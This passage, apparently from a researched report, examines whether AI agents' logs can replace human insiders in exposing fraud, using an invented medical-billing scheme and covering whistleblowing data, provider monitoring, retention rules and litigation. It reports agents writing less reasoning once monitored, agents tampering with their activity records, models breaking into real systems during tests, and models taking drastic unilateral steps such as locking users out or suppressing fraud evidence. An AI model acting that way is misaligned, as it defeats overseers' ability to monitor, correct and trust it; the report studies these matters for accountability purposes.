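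Choosing a false billing code is far easier than solving a 40-minute maths problem, so an agent could do it without writing down any reasoning. Its log would show the visit note followed directly by the claim. Written reasoning is more likely in a complicated scheme, such as moving money through several companies. Agents may also write less if they know about surveillance, since OpenAI found that they wrote noticeably less reasoning once told they were being monitored.

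Most of this research concerns monitors that try to stop an agent before it does harm. An investigator's job is easier in one way, because the harm has already happened and there is something definite to explain. But an investigator can't read reasoning that the agent never wrote down. O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that AI people cannot monitor undermines accountability, and that developers should not give up the ability to monitor AI to make it more capable.

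### Why recorded actions are stronger evidence

An agent has to send a claim to bill the insurer, even if it never writes down why it picked a false code. The result of a tool call also normally comes from another program, not the model. The visit note was in the practice's system before the agent opened it, and the insurer has its own copy of the claim. Without the reasoning text, investigators could still show that the agent received a note of a ten-minute visit and then billed for forty minutes.

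Copies held by outsiders are also useful because an agent may have access to its own log. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with records of their activity. In those cases, the agents' reasoning text still openly described what they were doing, so reasoning text sometimes helps expose false records of actions.

One false claim could be a mistake, but many can rule out some innocent explanations. Suppose investigators find 20 wrongly coded visits, and in all 20 the code is too high. If honest mistakes were independent and equally likely to go in either direction, the chance of this would be 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. The calculation rules out only random error. A badly written template could raise every code without anyone intending it, and the firm's lawyers would presumably argue that this is what happened. In the invented log, the evidence against that argument is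 the memory file, which records that the rule came from a message sent from the owner's account.

In a case against the owner, it may not matter much whether the agent's reasoning text is faithful, because the agent is not on trial. Investigators need to know what the owner asked for and what the agent reported back, and the messages between them record both. Faithfulness matters more when the owner's request seemed innocent and the agent supplied the illegal method.

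### What the log misses or buries

A log can be too large to read. If the firm sends 200 claims a day, 21 days a month, it sends 58,800 in 14 months. At five entries per claim, the log would contain 294,000 entries. A person who spent ten seconds on each would need about 20 working weeks to read them all.

Investigators can find the false claims without reading everything. If 5% of the claims are false, a random sample of 100 has a 99% chance of including at least one, and a simple program can compare the billed codes with the visit notes. Finding the owner's order is harder, because a random sample of 1,000 entries would have about a one in 300 chance of including it. In a small firm, investigators could read all of the owner's messages. In a company where hundreds of managers give instructions to agents, they would probably need software to search the messages, and a search for words like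 "fake" would miss an order like "level 5 from now on".

Another AI model could read the log and flag suspicious passages. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) notes that developers already commonly use one AI agent to review another's actions and reasoning. But the reviewing model can be misled too. Brodsky's *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (2026) reports on research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something went wrong. This is another reason to start from the agent's actions.

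Some principals run a model on their own hardware, so no provider has a copy of the records. Investigators could still prove the claims were false by comparing the insurer's file with the practice's notes, but the only copies of the owner's message would be on the owner's machines.

When several agents split the work, the evidence of fraud can be split between their logs. Suppose one agent turns visit notes into a list of patients and dates, and another agent, from a different vendor, assigns billing codes from that list. The first agent's log includes the visit's ten-minute length, but only the second agent's log includes the forty-minute billing code. Neither log looks suspicious by itself, so investigators would have to get both and match them by patient number and date. Plenty of honest firms divide work this way because one product reads documents well and another connects to the insurer,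 so the split is not a sign of guilt.

Even a perfect log may not show what an owner meant by a vague order, such as one to raise revenue per visit. Bosses gave clerks such orders long before AI, but a clerk can describe the tone of the order, what happened to the last employee who objected, and whether the owner changed the subject when asked what it meant. If an agent asked what the order meant, the log would contain the question and the owner's answer, or show that there was none.

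People can avoid leaving a record by speaking instead of writing, but this works less well with an agent than with a person. A voice assistant has to turn speech into something a model can process, so a spoken order to an agent often leaves a transcript or a recording, while a face-to-face conversation between two people usually leaves neither. In the invented log, the owner writes that Ames is "still" coming out too low, which suggests an earlier complaint. If the owner made that complaint aloud to an office manager, no log contains it, and investigators would need the manager to tell them what the owner said.

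## How an investigation starts when no human insider reports

The false claim for patient 2207 could sit in the billing firm's log for years without anyone else knowing, because the owner has no reason to show the log to outsiders and the insurer has already paid. When clerks did the billing, one of them might have told someone about a false claim like this.

### Who exposes fraud

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) regularly surveys fraud examiners about their cases. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 frauds from 143 countries and territories. Tips exposed 43% of them, almost three times the share that internal audit found. Employees gave 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%, while 14% were anonymous. Employee tips therefore exposed roughly a quarter of the frauds, or somewhat more if some of the anonymous tips also came from employees.

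Each respondent described the largest fraud they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The investigation had to be over, and the respondent had to be reasonably sure who was responsible, so the survey can't include frauds that nobody noticed. It also covers only fraud against the organisation the offender works for, such as a bookkeeper stealing from an employer. In the billing case, the firm itself is cheating an outsider, and its owner is unlikely to set up a hotline for reporting the firm's own fraud.

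Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied cases more like this one. They took 216 alleged frauds by large US companies from shareholder lawsuits, covering 1996 to 2004. For each, they read around 800 news articles to find out who had started the events that exposed it. For the energy company Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, not Sherron Watkins, the employee the press called the whistleblower.

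Employees exposed 17% of these frauds. The media and industry regulators exposed 13% each, auditors 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, 7%. The figure for employees may be too low, because an employee could have secretly tipped off the journalist who got the credit.

According to Dyck and colleagues, employees often learn about a fraud through their normal work, whereas a lawyer or a securities regulator has to go looking for it. A firm that gives that work to an AI agent removes the people who would have learned about the fraud this way.

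### Paying people to report

In healthcare, employees exposed 41% of the frauds in that sample, compared with 14% in other industries. Dyck and colleagues attribute the gap largely to financial rewards. The False Claims Act lets a private person sue over fraud against the US government and keep 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. The government pays for a large share of American healthcare. The Justice Department reported more than $6.8 billion in settlements and judgments under the Act for fiscal year 2025, when whistleblowers filed almost 1,300 new suits.

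A clerk at the billing firm could not use the Act if the insurer were a private company. But in 2024 the department began a pilot programme that also pays for tips about fraud against private health insurers, if the tip leads to a forfeiture of more than $1 million.

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. According to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), it received about 27,000 tips that year, some 12,000 of them from two people. It awarded more than $60 million to 48 people. Wang (2026) reports in *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* that total payouts have since risen slightly, while the average award has fallen to a record low.

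People who took part in a fraud can sometimes still receive a whistleblower award. In 2025, the SEC reduced four awards, rather than denying them, because the whistleblower had participated in the fraud or benefited from it. These programmes can therefore prompt some accomplices to report before any arrest, before they need to bargain over a sentence.

Reporting can also seriously harm employees' careers. In Dyck and colleagues' sample, 82% of the named employees alleged that they had been fired, had quit under duress or had seen their duties change significantly. An agent has no job to lose, but a reward can't motivate it either. Even if the billing firm has no clerks, an office manager or the contractor who set up the agent might still report the fraud for an award, provided they know about it.

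### Frauds that stay hidden

All these figures describe frauds that came to light. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how many stay hidden, using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, which had audited about a fifth of large US public companies, including Enron. After the Enron scandal, Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, and journalists and investors examined these companies with unusual suspicion.

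The method assumes that before the scandal Andersen's clients had committed fraud about as often as other companies. If so, any difference in how often those frauds surfaced afterwards comes from the extra scrutiny of Andersen's former clients. Suppose that scrutiny exposed old frauds at 9% of them, while ordinary scrutiny exposed old frauds at 3% of other companies. Ordinary scrutiny would then find at most one fraud in three, and possibly fewer, because even the extra scrutiny may have missed some.

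The invented numbers in that example give the same answer as the real data, from which Dyck and colleagues' best estimate is that 33% of frauds come to light (95% confidence interval 24% to 45%). The estimate varies with what counts as misconduct, from 29% for securities fraud that auditors found to 52% for cases that led to SEC enforcement releases. The study covered alleged misstatements by large public companies around 2000, and the rate for small billing firms could be quite different.

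Still, 33% is a better starting point than the invented 60% chance of an investigation used in the comparison with eight accomplices. Using 33% lowers the chance of getting the agent's log from 39% to 21%, and the figure for accomplices who stay silent until investigators arrive from 34% to 19%.

Replacing employees with agents could reduce detection further. If nobody else had found the 17% of known frauds that employees exposed, the detection rate would fall from 33% to 27%, and the chance of getting the log would fall to 18%. If the employees' share were 41%, as in healthcare, those rates would be 19% and 13%. These are worst cases, because someone else would have found some of the frauds later and most firms that use agents still have some staff.

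### Victims, banks and auditors

The insurer is the most obvious replacement for the clerks because it has every claim on file and loses money on the false ones. It can compare how often each doctor uses the most expensive code, level 5. If honest doctors bill 5% of visits at that level, a doctor with 400 visits would have about 20 such claims. A doctor with 240 would stand out, but one with 28 would not, because about one honest doctor in twenty would have at least that many by chance. The check therefore works best against schemes that inflate a large share of a doctor's visits. The insurer can run it without the agent's log, although the log could later prove that the unusual claims were false.

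Patients may notice a forty-minute visit on a statement from their insurer, but a patient who owes nothing has little reason to check. An auditor would compare the firm's books with its bank statements and find that they agree, because the insurer did pay. The bank would see ordinary payments from a well-known insurer. Banks and other financial institutions supplied only 3% of the tips in the ACFE survey.

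The same survey offers some support for replacing people with software. Automated monitoring typically exposed frauds after seven months, compared with 12 months for tips. But it found only a small share of the frauds, and those may have been easier to detect.

### Providers that monitor their customers

A provider could notice a fraud before the victim does, because the agent's requests pass through the provider's servers. If a request contained both the ten-minute visit note and the forty-minute claim, the provider's software could flag the code. Providers already look for some kinds of misuse. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) state that the company monitors use of its products and that people who break the rules may lose access.

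OpenAI's published cases of reporting users to the police mostly concern violence. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) opens with mass shootings, bombing attempts and threats against officials. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline for the number of referrals, so outsiders can't tell whether it is high or low. OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026).

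One referral led to a guilty plea in Florida. A man told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend before the end of the month, and OpenAI reported him to the FBI, according to 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026). Police received two months of his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. They also had screenshots the woman had kept of his threats to her. In August 2026 he admitted aggravated stalking and two other charges under a deal that gave him eight years' probation, with no prison time and no felony conviction on his record.

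An earlier case shows that a provider can find the right account and still not alert anyone. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the account of a user in Canada. After human reviewers looked at it, OpenAI banned the user but did not go to the police, because it found no sign of credible and imminent planning, its threshold for doing so. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that, according to Canadian police, she killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge about eight months later. The Logic reports that OpenAI has since changed its rules and told the Canadian government that it would now refer such an account.

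Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also looks for fraud. Its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists scams and fraud among seven kinds of misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic shared intelligence with the authorities "where appropriate", which leaves the decision to the company. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026) describes two police referrals by Anthropic within six weeks, one over an alleged threat to its chief executive, and points out that the company had published no threshold for either.

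The law mostly leaves this choice to providers. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026) notes that US and Canadian law allows companies to give officials personal information in an emergency but does not require it, and inflated medical bills are not that kind of emergency. An investigator with only a hunch about the billing firm could not get its data just by asking, because OpenAI answers government requests only if they come with valid legal process or involve a danger of death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2026).

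Providers report far more when the law requires it and the offence is easier to recognise. US companies must report child sexual abuse material they discover, and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the national clearinghouse for the first half of 2026. That is about 63,000 a quarter, compared with the roughly 200 police referrals. A similar duty for fraud would be much harder to meet, because a provider can check an image against a database of known material, but a false billing code looks like any other code.

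Scanning customers' records for fraud also raises a strong privacy objection. Suppose a provider scans a million business accounts, 1,000 of which involve fraud. If its software catches 90% of the frauds and wrongly flags 1% of the honest accounts, it will flag 900 fraudulent firms and 9,990 honest ones. To tell them apart, the provider's staff would have to read the records behind each alert. At a medical billing firm, those records include the medical notes of patients whom nobody suspects. A clerk who reports a fraud has also read those notes, but only because the job required it.

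### Break-ins that went unnoticed in Anthropic's records

Even a provider with complete records may not know what is in them. Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills by having them attack simulated computers. In some of these tests, a mistake in the setup gave the models internet access, and they broke into the systems of real organisations.

Anthropic had the transcripts but did not discover the incidents they recorded until after another company disclosed a similar problem. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began searching 141,006 of its own test runs, and by the following day it had identified three incidents, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The earliest dated from April, about three months before. Two of the three affected organisations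 had not noticed anything, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third.

The search also missed some transcripts. In August, while gathering material for an outside review, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed since January. The company then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

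Anthropic's search partly supports the argument that records can substitute for insider testimony, because it found three incidents in only a day once the company had a reason to look. But people at another company provided that reason. Anthropic also owned the transcripts and could search them for something specific, such as a public web address. A provider looking for billing fraud would have no equally simple sign to search for.

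### Agents that report their principals

An agent with access to email could contact the insurer itself. Some models have done similar things in tests. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a document about the model's abilities and risks, reports that when a user was committing serious wrongdoing and the model had suitable tools and instructions encouraging it to take initiative, it frequently took drastic steps, such as locking the user out of systems or emailing the media and law enforcement.

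Researchers have built tests to measure how often AI agents report misconduct. *AI Snitches Get Glitches* (2026) describes one, SnitchBench, which counts how often agents contact the authorities or the media after seeing evidence of great harm. In *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?*, Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) gave agents ordinary tasks in which the agents came across staged misconduct. Reporting rates varied widely between model families. They rose when the instructions told the agent to act morally, and fell when the task was more complex or the agent had more tools and a detailed workflow to follow.

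A billing agent would probably be among the least likely to report wrongdoing, since it has a detailed routine and nobody has told it to act as a moral guardian. Most models in the simulated-company experiment suppressed evidence of fraud, which also suggests that nobody can count on an agent to object.

Even a small tendency to report could matter over time, because an agent may decide afresh every day whether to report. If the billing agent had a 0.1% chance of reporting the fraud on each of the 294 working days in 14 months, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.999²⁹⁴, or about 25%, the same as the chance assumed for a single clerk. Three clerks had a 58% chance of producing at least one report because each decided independently, but three copies of the same model would probably make the same decision, so extra copies would add less than extra clerks.

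The same arithmetic applies to mistakes. If agents at a million honest firms each sent a false report once in 100,000 working days, they would send about 2,500 false reports in a year of 250 working days. A clerk who finds a strange code can ask a colleague whether the doctor recorded more time elsewhere, but an agent may have only the one note. It could also be fooled by a false document that someone planted to get a competitor investigated.

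Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, says that reporting severe misconduct to outsiders without permission could in principle be right once other options have run out. But it asks Claude to rule this out for now, because the model's judgement is not yet good enough, mistakes could do great harm and society has no arrangements for handling such reports. Claude can still object or refuse to continue. A refusal might stop the agent from submitting more false claims, but it would not tell the insurer about those already paid.

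### The three clerks

Suppose the first of the three clerks would have complained to the owner, the second would have called the insurer's fraud line, and the third would have kept quiet until federal agents arrived.

The agent acted somewhat like the first clerk when it warned the owner in a daily report that 16 of Ames's visits deserved a lower code. If the owner ignored the warning, the agent would start on the next day's claims, whereas a clerk might quit and tell a friend or the next employer why.

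The second clerk is the hardest to replace. The provider could report the scheme, but its published referrals are mostly about violence. The agent could report it only if its developer allowed unauthorised reports. The insurer's own statistics are the most likely source of suspicion, though a cautious scheme would probably not show up in them.

The log is much more like the third clerk, because investigators would learn nothing from either until they questioned the clerk or checked the log. But they may be slow to check it. The typical fraud in the ACFE survey went on for 12 months before anyone detected it, so log entries from its start would already be a year old.

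## How long agent logs are kept and who decides

A year-old log entry may be gone even if nobody tried to hide anything. Providers delete much of their customers' data on a schedule that depends on the product, the contract and the customer's settings. The billing firm can set any schedule for its own copies, so investigators who don't trust the owner would want the provider's copy.

### What providers keep

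The retention rules for consumers are in OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Businesses often connect their own software to a model through an application programming interface (API), and a billing agent would probably work this way. API data has separate retention rules, including those in Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, Google's *Abuse monitoring* and the developer documentation of OpenAI and Google.

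| Type of data | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved consumer chats | Until the user deletes them | Until the user deletes them | 18 months by default; users can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
| Deleted consumer chats | Up to 30 more days | Up to 30 more days | Up to 3 years if a human reviewer has read them |
| Temporary chats | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days on business plans | 72 hours |
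| Saved business chats | On the Enterprise plan, the customer's administrators decide | Until the customer deletes them | Depends on the business contract |
| API data | Up to 30 days in monitoring logs, longer for some features | Up to 30 days | 55 days for the Gemini developer API |
| Flagged content | Longer if needed to prevent harm | Up to 2 years, with risk scores for up to 7 | Up to 90 days on Google Cloud |

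If Claude users let Anthropic train models on their chats, the company may keep de-identified copies for up to five years. These copies would be of little use against the billing firm's owner unless investigators could link them to the owner's account. Anthropic's two-year retention period for flagged content would help only if the company's software flagged the false billing codes.

Agents often leave more data behind than chatbots because an agent that works for days must store its progress. OpenAI keeps data from its agents service until the customer deletes it. But a developer could build the same billing agent on OpenAI's Responses service, which stores results for 30 days by default and can run with almost no storage. Google's consumer agent, Gemini Spark, works only if the user lets Google save their activity, and Google lists a model's thinking steps among the data it collects. Google's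 Deep Research agent for businesses stores session data for seven days, according to Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*.

### Who can get zero data retention

Under zero data retention, the provider does not store a customer's inputs and outputs after processing them. OpenAI offers this to approved API customers, but not for its agents service. Google Cloud logs suspicious prompts to Google's ordinary models, but by default it exempts customers with a negotiated Master Agreement. To get zero data retention, those customers still need to avoid or switch off several features that store data, including one that is on by default.

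The arrangement covers only content. OpenAI separately collects account details, usage statistics and billing information, so investigators might learn that a firm sent a million requests in a month but not what those requests contained.

A medical billing firm whose agent reads patients' notes could have lawful reasons to want zero retention. In some cases the provider's terms require it. OpenAI's agreement for health data, for example, can cover its offline web search tool only in projects with zero retention. An investigator therefore could not treat zero retention as a sign of fraud.

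Anthropic restricted the option in June 2026, when it began keeping inputs and outputs from its most capable models, such as Claude Fable 5, for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. An attacker might send hundreds of versions of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through, and software that checks each request and then discards it could miss the pattern.

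Banks, hospitals and other customers found it hard to reconcile the new rule with their own duties. Anthropic designed an alternative with more than 100 of them and announced it in September 2026, according to its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The Stack reports that customers can store the monitored data in their own cloud accounts under their own retention policies. Anthropic's *Covered Models* states that eligible customers can use zero retention with Fable models for a limited time while the company rolls out the new system.

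OpenAI announced a similar design a few weeks before Anthropic did. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes software that looks for misuse across many requests while the content stays on the customer's infrastructure. OpenAI's staff receive only the type and severity of a problem.

These designs protect honest customers but weaken the records argument. A provider's log was valuable in the billing case because the owner could not alter it. If the log is in the firm's own cloud account, the owner may control the data and the deletion date. Anthropic's system also sends its alerts directly to the customer, so any alert about the false codes would go to the firm that was sending them.

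OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from a customer to investigate or prevent severe risks, and may then keep content that its software flags. It gives the customer written notice first, which would also warn a suspect.

With an open-weight model, the customer does not need a provider's permission to turn off or delete logs. The weights are the numbers that a model learned in training, and anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own computers. The program running the agent may still write a log, but no provider has a copy, and the customer can turn logging off or have the log erased every night.

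### The 14-month scheme under three arrangements

In the invented log, the owner sent the order about Dr. Ames on March 2. Suppose the scheme ended on April 30 of the following year, nobody deleted anything by hand, and no software flagged the account. Investigators might ask the provider for the log that day or six months later.

| Part of the log | Agent service that stores data until deletion | API with 30-day logs | Zero retention or a private computer |
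|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's order, March 2 | Available | Gone by April 1 of the first year | No provider copy |
| Claim 4471, March 11 | Available | Gone by April 10 of the first year | No provider copy |
| Final month's claims, if investigators ask on April 30 | Available | Available, about 4,200 claims | No provider copy |
| Anything at all, if they ask six months later | Available | Nothing | No provider copy |

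Google's 18-month default for consumers would preserve the owner's order until early September of the second year, four months after the scheme ended.

The 30-day log would contain only about 7% of the claims, but the insurer has the rest, and 7% is plenty to establish a pattern. The evidence of who ordered the false codes is harder to replace. The agent sends its saved rules to the model with each request, so the final month's log would still include the note "Ames: bill 99215". The owner's message, which explained where the rule came from, would have expired more than a year earlier. A clerk might remember for years that the owner wanted higher bills for Ames.

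The earlier comparison with eight accomplices therefore used too high a chance of survival, 80%, for providers that delete logs after 30 days. Suppose the chance that the relevant parts of the log survived were only 20%. If the other chances stayed the same (90% that the log exists, 33% that anyone investigates and 90% that investigators obtain it), the overall chance would fall from 0.9 × 0.33 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 21%, to 0.9 × 0.33 × 0.2 × 0.9, or about 5%.

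### Logging duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act sets a minimum period for keeping some logs. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These records must help people identify risks and major changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. For most systems, the article does not list specific contents such as prompts or reasoning text. But systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, must record when each use began and ended, which database they searched, the input that led to a match and who checked the result.

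Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires the company that puts a high-risk system on the market to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26(6) gives organisations that use such a system the same duty. Both articles require a longer period if the system's purpose calls for it, but other laws, especially data protection law, can override them. Banks follow the record-keeping rules of financial law instead.

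High-risk uses include choosing job applicants, assessing people's credit and setting the price of their health insurance. Even if a billing agent counted as high-risk, keeping its logs for six months would not be enough to preserve the owner's order, which would have been almost 14 months old when the scheme ended.

These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to delay them until December 2, 2027 for most uses on the list, and until August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as toys and lifts.

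The billing firm already has a narrower duty under US health privacy law, because the HIPAA Security Rule requires firms that handle electronic patient records to record and examine activity in the systems that contain them. Such a log might show that the agent opened patient 2207's note at 09:14, but the rule does not require the firm to record why. It also sets no specific retention period for these logs.

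### Compulsory records in finance

US financial regulators have much more experience with mandatory record-keeping. SEC Rule 17a-4 requires broker-dealers, which trade securities for customers or for themselves, to keep communications about their business for at least three years and some core records, such as ledgers, for six. If the billing firm had to follow the three-year rule, the owner's order would still exist 22 months after the scheme ended.

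The rule also addresses the risk of a suspected firm controlling the evidence. Firms that keep electronic records must use either storage that prevents changes or a system that tracks every change and can recreate the original. A senior officer or an outside company must also promise regulators access to the records. A similar promise could cover agent logs stored in a customer's own cloud account. Brokers that use AI must follow the existing rules, but it is unclear how far an agent's private reasoning counts as a business communication.

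The Consolidated Audit Trail is a central database that keeps a record of orders outside the firm. On May 6, 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour, and regulators took months to reconstruct the trading. The SEC responded by requiring the database, and brokers began reporting to it in 2020. They report each order for US-listed shares and options, and every later change, cancellation and trade, by 8 a.m. on the next trading day. Exchanges report too, so a trader who wanted to hide an order would have to falsify several companies' records.

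A comparable system for medical billing would receive each agent's claims every day but add little to what the insurer already has on file. The audit trail records what traders did, but evidence of their reasons has to come from other sources, such as messages. It has also raised objections over cost and privacy. In February 2025, the SEC stopped requiring brokers to report the names, addresses and birth years of individual customers.

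Traders can avoid leaving a record of their reasons by using a channel that their employer does not archive. In December 2021, JPMorgan's brokerage business agreed to pay $125 million to the SEC and $75 million to the derivatives regulator because employees had discussed business by text message, WhatsApp and personal email. Managers responsible for enforcing the rules had done it too. By early 2025, similar cases against other firms had brought total fines to more than $3 billion. The SEC has largely stopped bringing such cases under its new leadership.

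The fines show that a logging rule can be widely ignored even in a heavily supervised industry. An employee could similarly use a personal AI account to avoid an office agent whose logs are archived. That would conceal less than an encrypted messaging app, because consumer AI services normally save chats until the user deletes them.

### The New York Times and OpenAI's chats

A court can order a provider to keep records even if no law requires it to. Companies also generally have a duty to preserve relevant evidence once they expect a lawsuit or an investigation.

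The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that OpenAI had used the newspaper's articles without permission to train its models. The Times wanted ChatGPT conversations as evidence of how often the chatbot reproduced its journalism. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output data that it would otherwise have deleted. By then the case was more than 16 months old, so some of the chats users had deleted in the meantime were presumably gone.

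The order applied to ordinary ChatGPT accounts and to API customers without zero retention, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). It did not cover the Enterprise or education plans. It also did not cover customers with zero retention, because OpenAI stored none of their content. An order like this would not have preserved the logs of a billing agent that ran under either exempt arrangement.

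Some users were angry to learn that OpenAI was keeping chats they had deleted. VentureBeat quoted the software engineer Simon Willison, who warned that paying customers might switch to providers whose retention policies the order did not affect. OpenAI called the demand an overreach that conflicted with its privacy promises.

OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on September 26, 2025. In an October update, the company said it was still storing limited data from April to September 2025 in a separate system, but would no longer have to keep any conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK.

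The dispute then moved from keeping chats to handing them over. Сизов (2026) reports in *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* that the plaintiffs had wanted 120 million conversations and OpenAI negotiated the sample down to 20 million. OpenAI still objected to producing all 20 million. On December 2, 2025, Wang refused to reconsider her production order, and the district judge upheld it on January 5, 2026.

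Susskind (2026) explains in *Discoverability of AI Data* that the court found the logs relevant and the demand proportionate. It decided that removing users' identities and restricting access to the data reduced the privacy risk enough. Earlier in the case, Wang had rejected OpenAI's request for the newspaper's own AI logs. She found them irrelevant to the main issue, and checking more than 80,000 entries for confidential legal material would have taken an estimated 1,300 hours.

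In July 2026, the Times and other news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI, accusing it of deleting logs and hiding for two years that it had tools to search them, Law360 reports. According to Сизов, they also say OpenAI deleted billions of outputs after the suit began and replaced millions of conversations in the sample. The sample OpenAI handed over had reportedly lost so much text to redaction that the court called it unusable. The plaintiffs also say an OpenAI engineer testified in April that the company already had a database of about 78 million anonymised conversations and had used it to look for copying.

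The case suggests that a large provider can keep far more than it normally does if a court orders it to. But anonymised chats suit a copyright case, in which the plaintiffs want to know how often something happened across millions of users. Fraud investigators would need one customer's conversations with the name attached, before the provider deleted them on its normal schedule.

### Prompts that nobody kept

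A court can also order a party to disclose a record that was never complete. In the expert-witness case that Minerva26 describes, an environmental group was suing over a Shell fuel terminal in New Haven, Connecticut, and its expert was the Harvard historian Naomi Oreskes. A colleague ran her AI searches in 2025 with OpenAI's GPT-4o, through an API on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. That August, the group told Shell that nobody had stored the experimental prompts.

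In May 2026, a magistrate judge ordered the group to disclose any prompts the team had used to produce the expert's report. District Judge Vernon Oliver upheld the order in November and set a deadline of December 18. The parties' 2024 agreement on which expert materials to exchange did not mention AI. The ruling gives future litigants a strong reason to save prompts from the start, though it cannot recover any that were not saved.

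In another case, an expert's prompts did become public. *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault* (Koebler, 2026), which takes its title from one of the prompts, describes an expert who used ChatGPT to write a report defending the manufacturer 3M in a lawsuit over an explosion that killed three people. The products may explain part of the difference, since ChatGPT saves ordinary chats by default, while a team that uses an API often has to set up its own storage. One of the two records was incomplete even though neither expert was trying to conceal a crime.

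### Should the law require agents to keep logs?

Privacy is the main reason for keeping logs only a short time. A 14-month log of the billing agent's work would expose about 14 times as many patients' visits to a hacker as a 30-day log. Courts have similar worries about their own cases. Robinson reports that in December 2025 the federal court in Kansas added a model clause to its standard confidentiality order. The clause requires parties that put confidential documents into an AI tool to make sure those documents are deleted when the case ends.

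European law would make a general logging duty difficult. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, companies may collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose and must not keep it in identifiable form for longer than that purpose requires. The possibility that some customer is a fraudster is a weak reason to keep everyone's data. In 2014, the EU's highest court struck down a law that required telecoms companies to keep records of everyone's calls and messages for between six months and two years, even though the law did not cover what people said.

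Supporters of compulsory logs can reply that businesses have always had to keep some records, and that agents replace people who would otherwise remember what happened. A voluntary system also lets the firms with the most to hide choose the shortest retention period. Storage is cheap. If each of the billing agent's 294,000 entries took up 2,000 characters, the whole log would be about 0.6 gigabytes, which fits easily on a phone. Protecting that data and answering legal requests for it would cost far more than storing it.

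Much of the disagreement is about content, and a law could require less than a full transcript. The firm might have to keep the owner's instructions and the agent's actions for three years but could delete the reasoning text sooner. For each medical note, the log could store the patient number and a digital fingerprint, a short string of characters calculated from the file that would change if anyone edited the file. Investigators could get the original from the doctor's practice and check that it matched. This would protect patients better, but deleting the reasoning text could remove the only sign that the agent had noticed the conflict between the note and the code.

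A law requiring agent logs to be kept would be easiest to apply to large providers and to industries that already have inspectors, such as finance and healthcare. Providers could keep an independent copy of the logs, but a strict duty to do so would end zero retention for the customers it covered, and some of those customers would move to foreign providers or to open-weight models.

If the billing firm ran an open-weight model on its own computers, the law could still require it to keep a log, but no outside company would have a copy. An inspector who found no log could prove that the firm broke the logging rule without proving fraud, as regulators did when firms failed to archive messages. The fine would have to be large to persuade an owner to keep a log that could lead to a prison sentence.

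## Deletion and alteration of logs by the principal

A principal who still has a log when someone starts asking questions can try to delete or change it. In a recent American lawsuit, a chief executive deleted some of his ChatGPT conversations, but the court learned much of their content because he had told colleagues about them.

### The chats that Krafton's chief executive deleted

In 2021 the South Korean games company Krafton bought Unknown Worlds, the studio that makes the underwater game *Subnautica*, for $500 million. Krafton promised a further payment of up to $250 million, called an earnout, that depended on the studio's revenue. For each dollar of revenue above $69.8 million, Krafton would owe $3.12, up to the maximum. The contract left the studio's two founders and its chief executive, Ted Gill, in control, and Krafton could fire them only for serious misconduct.

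The studio planned to release *Subnautica 2* in August 2025. In May, Krafton's finance team projected an earnout of $191.8 million, or $242.2 million in the best case. Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, had led the purchase of the studio and worried that paying the earnout would make him look like a "pushover". Vice Chancellor Will's opinion for the Delaware court that heard the case, *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (2026), recounts what Kim did next.

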